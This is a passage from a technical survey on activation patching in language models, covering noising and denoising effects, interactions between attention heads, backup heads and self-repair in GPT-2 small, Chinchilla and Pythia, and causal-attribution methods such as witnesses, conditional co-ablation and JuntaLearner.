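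*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* had reported the same anomaly in 2024 for connections between components. Disabling the complete model did less damage than disabling the circuit, both for IOI and for the greater-than task described below. The figure of 4.75 is a correct estimate of the effect of removing the circuit, but it is not the circuit's share of the model's performance, because a share cannot exceed the whole.

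The distinction matters because some researchers measure a circuit's completeness by the damage from removing it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness this way, whereas the original IOI study tested it subset by subset. Under the 2025 definition, a circuit can score better by leaving out heads that push towards the wrong answer.

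### Interactions between components

The interaction discussed so far is between a component and its bypass. Ablating several components together adds interactions among them. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is the cost of ablating both minus the costs of ablating each alone:

Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅),

where Y({A}) is the output with A ablated and Y(∅) is the clean output. If it is positive, ablating either component costs more once the other is gone. If it is negative, ablating either costs less.

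Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a whole group is the sum of its members' noising effects plus the cross-interactions of every pair, triple and larger subset. For the 26 circuit heads, the individual noising effects add up to about 5.7 and the denoising effects to about 3.5, so neither sum matches the effect of ablating all 26 together, which is 4.75. The circuit has about 67 million subsets of two or more heads, too many to measure.

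The S-inhibition heads have a negative cross-interaction with every duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head, 36 pairs in all. We would expect this if these earlier heads supply the S-inhibition heads' input. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 alone causes a drop of 1.214, but the drop is only 0.711 when induction head 5.5 is already ablated, because 8.6 then has less signal to pass on.

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, the largest being +0.630 for 8.6 and 10.7. (The June version printed these signs reversed.) Positive interactions can come from a chain as well as from redundancy. Ablating 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.249 on its own, but by only 0.619 after 8.6 has been ablated. Head 10.7 therefore suppresses the right answer less when 8.6 is not helping the name movers select it. The sign is positive because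 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference.

Three of the backup heads hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, as described earlier, although the backups were the obvious place to look for redundancy. For each backup head, the next table shows its own interaction alongside the change in its noising effect when all three name movers are ablated.

| Backup head | Resembles a name mover in the intact model | Own interaction | Change when the name movers go |
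|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.368 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.100 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | −0.132 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | No | −0.074 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.015 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.181 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | No | +0.002 | +0.596 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the sign of a backup head's interaction does not predict its response. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all have negative interactions, which might seem necessary for a backup, but head 11.2 responds the most and has almost no interaction of its own.

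Patching a head fixes its output, so the head's interaction depends only on what later components do with that output. A backup head compensates when the loss of a name mover changes the backup's input, so this behaviour contributes to the name mover's interaction rather than the backup's. In the toy network, P has an interaction of −3 and the backup B has none. Head 11.2 is in the last layer, followed only by an MLP and the final normalization, so its interaction could hardly have been large.

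Testing pairs does not find every backup either. When only 9.9 is ablated, the effect of 11.2 changes by just 0.008, compared with 0.596 when all three name movers are ablated. None of the eight backups has a cross-interaction with 9.9 above 0.146, which is small next to 9.9's own interaction of −2.281. Much of that interaction must come from other components or from larger groups. (A later section examines the role of the negative name movers.)

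### Two MLPs in the greater-than task

In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt gives the first year as 1701, so almost any ending is valid. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. They ablated the early MLPs of GPT-2 small by replacing each one's output with its average over corrupted prompts.

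Hanna and colleagues, who described this circuit in 2023, had found a chain in which each early MLP relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain should have negative cross-interactions throughout, because ablating an early MLP takes away some of the later ones' input. Four of the six pairs fit this prediction, including MLP 0 with each of the others. The two exceptions both involve MLP 2:

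| Pair | Ablating the first | Ablating the second | Ablating both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 1.107 | +0.216 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | | | | +0.134 |

Ablating MLP 1 and MLP 2 together does 24% more damage than the sum of their separate effects. When MLP 2 is already ablated, the damage from ablating MLP 1 rises from 0.374 to 0.590. Their functions therefore overlap, and MLP 2 partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1. The cross-interaction is similar (+0.194) when the replacement comes from each prompt's own corrupted partner instead of an average, so the overlap does not depend on the choice of replacement. No earlier study had ablated these MLPs together, so unlike for the IOI circuit, there was no known redundancy to check the result against.

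### How far AND and OR gates explain the results

Only noising detects an input to an AND gate, and only denoising detects an input to an OR gate, so the interaction is positive for AND and negative for OR. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, since either the primary head or its backup is enough.

The early heads fit the AND pattern closely. Head 3.0, for example, has a noising effect of 0.544 and a denoising effect of zero. Head 9.9 is close to the OR pattern, although noising it still has some effect. Head 9.6 fits neither gate. Its clean output helps in the corrupted run and hurts in the clean one, as happens with an exclusive-or gate, whose output is on only when exactly one input is on. In an AND or OR gate, switching an input on can never switch the output off, so noising and denoising can't have effects of opposite sign.

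The sign of an interaction is also not enough to identify a logic gate. Negative name mover 10.7 has a positive interaction, as an input to an AND gate would, but it lowers the correct answer's score in both patching directions. Backup name mover 11.2 has almost no interaction, as if its contribution were simply additive, but that contribution changes sign when the name movers are removed.

Gates may describe single connections better than whole heads. Chen and colleagues classified each connection into a component by which patching direction detects it. They labeled a connection AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER (contributions add up) if both do. They then removed one or two connections of the same type into a component in GPT-2 small, on the IOI task, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND connections changed the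 output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it considerably more than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect.

The AND and ADDER results support the classification because the classification does not use pairs. The OR result for single removals is less informative, since noising a connection already removes it, and the connection was labeled OR because noising had missed it. Matching the connections to known head functions gives better support. OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, while AND gates typically combined different functions. The labels still depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two numbers roughly equal.

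*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still uses the gate reading, applying the same three labels to circuits in models that undergo further training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers, uses the related language of necessity and sufficiency. Its default is noising, which it treats as a test of necessity, and it calls denoising "the symmetric choice", a test of sufficiency.

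Whether a component appears necessary or sufficient depends on the prompt pair. The S-inhibition heads seem insufficient with unrelated names, but denoising finds most of them when the corrupted prompt contains both "Mary" and "John". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that noising the attention output of layer 24 did much more damage than denoising it repaired, and interprets this as "more necessary than sufficient". In the decomposition, this difference is a positive interaction. It could come from an AND gate, but the two scores alone are not enough to identify the gate's other input.

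### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against trying to remove interactions from patching results. Symmetric prompts make the average interaction small, but they also change which heads the experiment finds. Denoising leaves the interaction out, but then most of the heads that detect the repeated name drop out of the ranking. Removing every interaction would require testing all combinations of components, which is infeasible in a large model. The researchers recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result, as some epidemiologists do for interactions between causes of disease.

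To use interaction as a warning sign, a researcher who has already noised a component needs only one more patched run, plus the corrupted run if that is not already available. A value of −2.281 for head 9.9 is enough to show that its small noising effect is not a reliable measure of its importance. The case for using interaction to work out what a head does is weaker, because the IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had already identified their functions by other experiments, including ablations of whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions may be hard to interpret in models where functions are spread across many components.

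A component also can't be safely ignored just because its interaction is near zero. Head 11.2 and the backup in the toy network would both be wrongly ignored on that basis. The interaction can identify a component whose loss others may compensate for, but it doesn't reliably identify the components that compensate. Finding those requires ablating several components together, and the next section covers methods for choosing which ones.

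Another option is to combine the two directions into one score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* ranks components by the average of their noising and denoising effects, which gives each component half of its interaction. Head 9.9 would then score 1.43 and S-inhibition head 8.6 would score 0.60, so both would remain visible. But head 9.6 would score 0.31, which hides that its effect reverses sign.

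In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) also average the two directions, but they report each one separately because the average can hide a weak result in one direction. They studied how Pythia-410M, a small open model, shifts its preference between two answer words when the proportions of two symbols in the prompt change. They looked for a set of heads that would remove this shift when ablated and reproduce it when patched. With one ordering of the symbols, a single head was nearly enough for both, scoring 0.906 for removal and 0.974 for recovery, where 1 is perfect. With the order reversed, even twelve heads scored only 0.655 and 0.759.

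## Redundant components and scores for whole sets

Philosophers who study causation have a standard example of a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Under the usual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so by this test her throw was not a cause, even though it plainly caused the bottle to shatter.

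Philosophers call this preemption. In the original toy network, P corresponds to Suzy and B to Billy. B outputs nothing while P works but supplies 3 of the 4 units when P is removed. Research on preemption has produced a definition that counts Suzy's throw as a cause, and a recent method for finding circuits draws on it.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most causal work on neural networks applies the but-for test to one component at a time and therefore systematically misses redundant causes. One kind of redundancy is preemption, and he counts backup heads as an example. The other is overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it. In a network, two neurons might both raise the activation of a third, which levels off once one of them is active. Ablating either neuron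 then changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects such cases to be common, since engineers can prune trained networks without much loss of performance.

Mueller considers preemption the easier case, because researchers can ablate the components they already know and look for others that begin to matter. With overdetermination, they have no known components to start from and may have to search over sets of components. If a backup compensates fully, ordinary ablation misses both the primary component and the backup. Mueller writes that it would miss only the backup, but this is true only when the backup compensates partially. The IOI name movers come close to full compensation, since ablating all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%.

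Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when a search covers many, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the misses would be concentrated in the more redundant kinds. He also argues that puzzles about all-or-nothing causes still apply to networks, where effects come in degrees, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold and so treat each one as either a cause or not.

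Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss the early steps of a computation. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one such search had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but no features that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of the final output. He found features for single numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second and for increasing sequences in the third.

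Mueller wants to keep using counterfactuals, because researchers can intervene on a network at will. He recommends more varied data and interventions, such as switching on a component where it is normally inactive.

### Holding a witness fixed

To distinguish Suzy from Billy, a model of the case has to include whose rock hits as well as who throws. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses five variables that are each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

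SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing the event prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Interpretability researchers use the term "witnesses" for the variables they hold fixed. The witness for Suzy's throw is BH, which we hold at 0 because Billy's rock did not hit. With BH fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. No witness makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1) whether or not he throws.

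Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Pearl, also allowed values that had not occurred, such as Billy not throwing. This gave implausible results in other cases. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The first version counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

Holding BH at its actual value gives the natural direct effect of Suzy's throw, just as freezing B at its clean value showed that P contributes 4. Assuming that Billy does not throw gives a controlled direct effect. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that fixing everything off a path at its actual value lets us follow causation along that path, though it concedes that this looks ad hoc at first. Path patching isolates a path in a network the same way.

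Witnesses do not solve overdetermination. If lightning and a dropped match both occur, and either is enough to burn down a forest, the forest still burns when one is removed and the other is held at its actual value. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Similarly, freezing a backup at its clean-run value reveals the primary component's effect only to the extent that the backup was inactive in that run.

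The result also depends on the choice of variables. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Pearl, requires a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. In a network, this means dividing the model into small enough components. If P and B were one component, a researcher could not freeze B alone. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes a search that finds BH automatically in the rock-throwing example, but a language model has far more candidates to search.

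### Scoring a head by how much its effect grows

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups in the way Mueller suggested. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components. The method ablates each remaining component u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already ablated, and scores it by how much its effect grows:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S+u}) − E(z − z_u).

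Here z stands for the logits of the intact model, and the subscripts list what has been ablated. E measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change v, it is the variance of v across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p:

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ,

averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no change, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities as they were. The score does not require knowing the right answer.

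In the toy network, ablating B has no effect while P is present and an effect of 3 once P is gone, so B scores high. A component that the network never uses has no effect in either condition and scores zero. Because the score is the second effect minus the first, a component that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that certain scores computed from the intact model cannot make this distinction. Their proof constructs a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with activation 1:

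logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w.

The vector w is the contribution the model needs, and q is 1 if S is present and 0 if not. When S is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and the derivative of the logits with respect to b is zero. The same holds for n, which does not appear in the formula. The two components therefore have identical activations, derivatives and ablation effects, so any score based on these three quantities is the same for both. When S is absent, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

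The proof covers only scores that use those three quantities for one component at a time. An intact model can contain other clues, such as which components tend to be active together.

### Backups in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using zero ablation and taking the three name movers as S. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
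|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the backups causes a loss of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 after the name movers have been ablated. We would expect ablating a primary group and its backups together to cause a loss well above the sum of their separate losses.

The word "redundancy" can also refer to the opposite pattern. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated related features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry overlapping information and that the model has no AND gates requiring several of them at once. The ratios make backups among these features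 unlikely, but they don't rule out AND gates, which also give a ratio below 1 because removing one input does as much damage as removing them all.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score finds the backups by using it to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

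| Basis of the ranking | Model state | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score tested | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Comparing the two states matters, since ablation effects from either state alone do much worse. The choice of heads in S also matters. Sixteen other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage from removing them, gave an average AUC of only about 0.40. The last two rows show that information from the intact model can also identify these backups, although attention to the right name helps only if the researcher already knows what the backups do.

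The top of the ranking is unreliable despite the AUC of 0.941. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were among the top 20. The list of backups is also imperfect, because three of them hardly responded to the loss of the name movers under noising. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from incorrect labels.

### Preventing the backups from responding

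When the name movers are ablated, another head's effect can grow without that head compensating for the loss. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is the part of the compensation that depends on their response. Ablating them instead lowered it by 1.02, because ablation also removes what they were already contributing.

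Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the known backups did. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation. But freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the best intact-model gradient score caused a drop of 1.36, and none of them is on the list of backups. Many heads outside the list evidently respond as well.

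Direct logit attribution supports this. The name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference before their removal. Afterwards, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads went from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Slightly more than half of the compensation from heads therefore came from outside the group named for it. (A later section discusses heads that compensate by opposing the answer less.)

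Matching the model's overall response also does not show that a circuit contains the right heads. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both a circuit and the whole model, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and by 0.24 after adding the eight heads with the highest growth scores. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of those eight was a known backup.

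The method worked less well on other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, then froze each remaining head separately to measure how much it compensated. The rank correlation between this measure and the growth score was 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but too weak to predict which heads compensate most. Even for name movers, the score is much better at finding the listed backups than at predicting how much each head responds.

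In eight other models, the researchers removed the main induction heads plus ten more heads, chosen by a different method each time. The total damage was on average 6.7 times as large with heads chosen by the growth score as with random heads, and 6.9 times as large with heads chosen by the best gradient score, which is computed only from the intact model. The growth score's advantage on IOI therefore did not appear in this test. The growth score also needs the primary set as an input, and a primary component with a good backup is hard to find by ablation.

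### Averaging over sets and witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to do without a known primary set. (The first author also led *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.) They patch a set of components M while holding a set of later components W, the witnesses, at their values from the starting prompt. For noising, the effect is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).

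The first term is the ordinary clean output. If the components are treated as the exposure, the formula gives the natural direct effect of patching M, with the sign reversed. "Direct" here includes every route that avoids W, so later components outside W can still respond. If the prompt is treated as the exposure, the formula gives a path-specific effect.

A researcher rarely knows which witnesses to choose, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over randomly drawn sets M and W and call the result a witness-integrated set effect. On the IOI task, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups seemed more important. Using witnesses reversed the ranking, with scores of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

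The intact model still loses 0.14 when someone removes the name movers, despite their higher score of 1.16, because the backups can still compensate. The new ranking is better for identifying which heads contribute most in the clean run, while the old one is better for predicting the result of an intervention.

Averaging makes the scores harder to interpret. In the toy network, noising P causes a drop of 1 if B can respond and 4 if B is held fixed. If B is a witness half the time, P's score is 2.5, which neither experiment produces. Choosing witnesses more or less often would change this score. Holding witnesses fixed can also block the paths through which a component contributes. An S-inhibition head acts mainly through the name movers, so holding them fixed hides its contribution along with any compensation.

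Drawing sets of components creates a further difficulty. One version of the method scores a component by the average effect of sets that contain it minus the average effect of sets of the same size that don't. We can compute this score for the toy network with an unused component N and no witnesses. Noising P alone has an effect of 1, noising P and B together has an effect of 4, and adding N to a set never changes the effect.

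| Component | Sets of one | Sets of two | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| N | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2 |

Patching two components at a time distinguishes the backup, B, from the unused component, N, which patching one at a time cannot do. But N scores −2 even though it does nothing, because a set containing N has only one place left for P or B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a component with no causal role may not score zero, and they use only the order of the scores.

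Random sampling takes too many runs in a large model, so they also developed JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets to test. It gives each attention head a trainable number. At each step, it adds random noise to these numbers, patches the k heads with the highest totals, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets whose patching does more damage. It starts with large sets, which can include a component together with its backup, and then reduces k to separate the members. For GPT-2 small, k went from 20 to 10, then 6, 3 and 1.

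JuntaLearner's final ranking adds up the adjustments made during training, after rescaling them and limiting extreme values, so it is even further from an effect with a clear definition. But the computation it needs does not depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than separate patching.

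### Circuits that suffice and circuits whose removal disables

Researchers turn a ranking into a circuit by keeping the top few components. They can then test whether the circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary, but backup components make the two tests disagree. Faithfulness tests sufficiency by measuring how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves on its own. The test of necessity, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "kill", measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers corrupt the circuit. Both scores are fractions of the behaviour lost by corrupting every candidate component.

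| Circuit in the toy network | Faithfulness | Kill |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |
| P and B | 1 | 1 |

P alone can produce the full behaviour, but removing P disables only a quarter of it. A circuit's kill score is 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside it, so removing a circuit disables the behaviour only if the remaining components cannot produce it.

Chen and colleagues work out the smallest circuit of each kind for the AND, OR and ADDER gates described earlier. Suppose the output adds two terms, one that needs both A₁ and A₂ and another that needs either A₃ or A₄. The smallest sufficient circuit, which preserves the full output, contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest disabling circuit, whose removal destroys the output, contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. In general, a sufficient circuit needs every input to an AND gate but only one to an OR gate,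 and a disabling circuit needs the reverse. Both need all the inputs to an ADDER gate.

This explains why circuit searches based on noising can return different results each time. Once a greedy search removes one input to an OR gate without visible damage, the other becomes essential, so which one it keeps depends on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues added a denoising criterion to three existing search methods. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and repeated searches produced more similar circuits. Faithfulness was about the same, as the theory predicts, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better by the usual standard.

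Patching single components in both directions can still miss a dormant backup like B in the toy network. Finding a complete circuit therefore also requires testing sets of components or using a method like conditional co-ablation.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings on five tasks in each of three models. Besides faithfulness and kill, they used a "net" score, which is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks from removing the same circuit. The averages below give extra weight to small circuits.

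| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than noising heads one at a time. The second row makes JuntaLearner look better than it is, because the researchers chose each setting using the same score shown in that row. Training on progressively smaller sets worked better than training on single heads throughout, which supports scoring components in groups.

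The evidence for using witnesses is weaker. None of the settings in the first row used them, and holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, doing so raised the net score but lowered the other two. Witnesses may add little when the sampled sets already include both a component and its backup. They may also block the paths through which early heads normally have their effects.

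Comparing JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, another learned ranking, shows how the training objective affects the circuit. Matryoshka Attribution learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit itself. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher faithfulness in eight, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in twelve.

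A high kill score can also come from damaging parts of the model that many tasks share. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient method matched the best kill scores on four of the five tasks but had a negative net score on three. Its top-ranked heads overlapped across tasks more than twice as much as those found by noising each head, so removing them harmed the other tasks too.

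## Self-repair in larger language models

Most of the evidence for compensation so far comes from GPT-2 small and one kind of sentence about names. Two studies looked for it in larger models, one on factual prompts and the other on ordinary text. Both treat the component as the exposure and everything later in the network as the mediator.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they measured how each attention layer and each MLP layer affected the model's top-ranked token. They used direct logit attribution to measure the direct effect and resample ablation with 15 other prompts to measure the total effect.

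The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two effects had a low correlation in all but the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many MLP layers lowered the top token's score in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues called erasure, and lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

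They illustrate the two responses with a toy output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, at 0 under erasure and at u under self-repair. Freezing f while setting x to 0 lowers y by u in both cases. Telling them apart requires looking at f's contribution in the intact network, which is −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

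For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. A straight line fit best for attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was from the layer's direct effect, not how much of the loss the network recovered. The slope measures recovery, and it was below 1 for every layer past 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

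Attention layers supplied more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early than when it was late. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, but almost all of it came from MLPs whose contributions had become less negative, so this layer is a poor example of new heads replacing old ones.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on text from The Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They used up to a million tokens per model and measured the logit of the token that actually came next, after subtracting the average of all logits. They define

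self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in that token's logit after resample ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token and its replacement contributes nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is the compensation term defined earlier, Y(c', L(c')) − Y(c', L(c)).

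A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied too much for a simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". Even for a single head, ablation lowered the logit by close to the full direct effect on some tokens and raised it on others. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M often had large direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the change in the logit. The results for single heads were no cleaner than those for whole layers ablated in Chinchilla, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to be.

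The measure covers several different outcomes. The table shows them for a head whose removal takes away a direct contribution of 0.5.

| Change in logit | Self-repair measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage: later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |

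When a head lowers the correct token's logit, repair makes the measure negative. For example, if removing the head should raise the logit by 0.5 but later components offset part of the change and it rises by only 0.2, the measure is −0.3. Averaging over heads or tokens with effects of both signs can therefore hide repair, because positive and negative values cancel.

Repair and breakage can also happen in the same run. If one later head's contribution rises by 0.4 and another's falls by 0.3 because it depended on the missing output, the measure gives only 0.1. Because the measure is a net figure, a value near zero does not show that later components were unaffected by the ablation.

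### Repair by normalization

In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can compensate when a head in the last layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads, and it came from the final normalization.

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length once its mean has been subtracted. Let r be the stream, h the change that the ablation makes to it, and w the unembedding direction for the right token. We leave out constant terms and write S' for the scale after the ablation. Then

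logit before = (r · w) / S

logit after = ((r + h) · w) / S' = (S/S') · (logit before + ΔDE),

because ΔDE, measured with the original scale, is (h · w) / S. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · ΔDE.

If the scale stays the same, the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S' is greater than 1, and the division amplifies everything left in it. For example, take a logit of 15, a direct loss of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02:

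Δlogit = 0.02 · 15 + 1.02 · (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21.

The self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the direct loss, even though no later component contributed to it. If the ratio were the same but the original logit were above 25.5, the ablation would raise the logit.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shortens the stream because components often write in similar directions. Removing a head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens it, and replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S' was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had supported that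 token, so the choice of replacement value alone can cause overcorrection.

Rushing and Nanda estimated the share of self-repair due to normalization by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLPs from the total. The remainder offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. This figure is rough because the ratios for single tokens were so extreme that they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization offsets 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later parts of the network restore 60% of a direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

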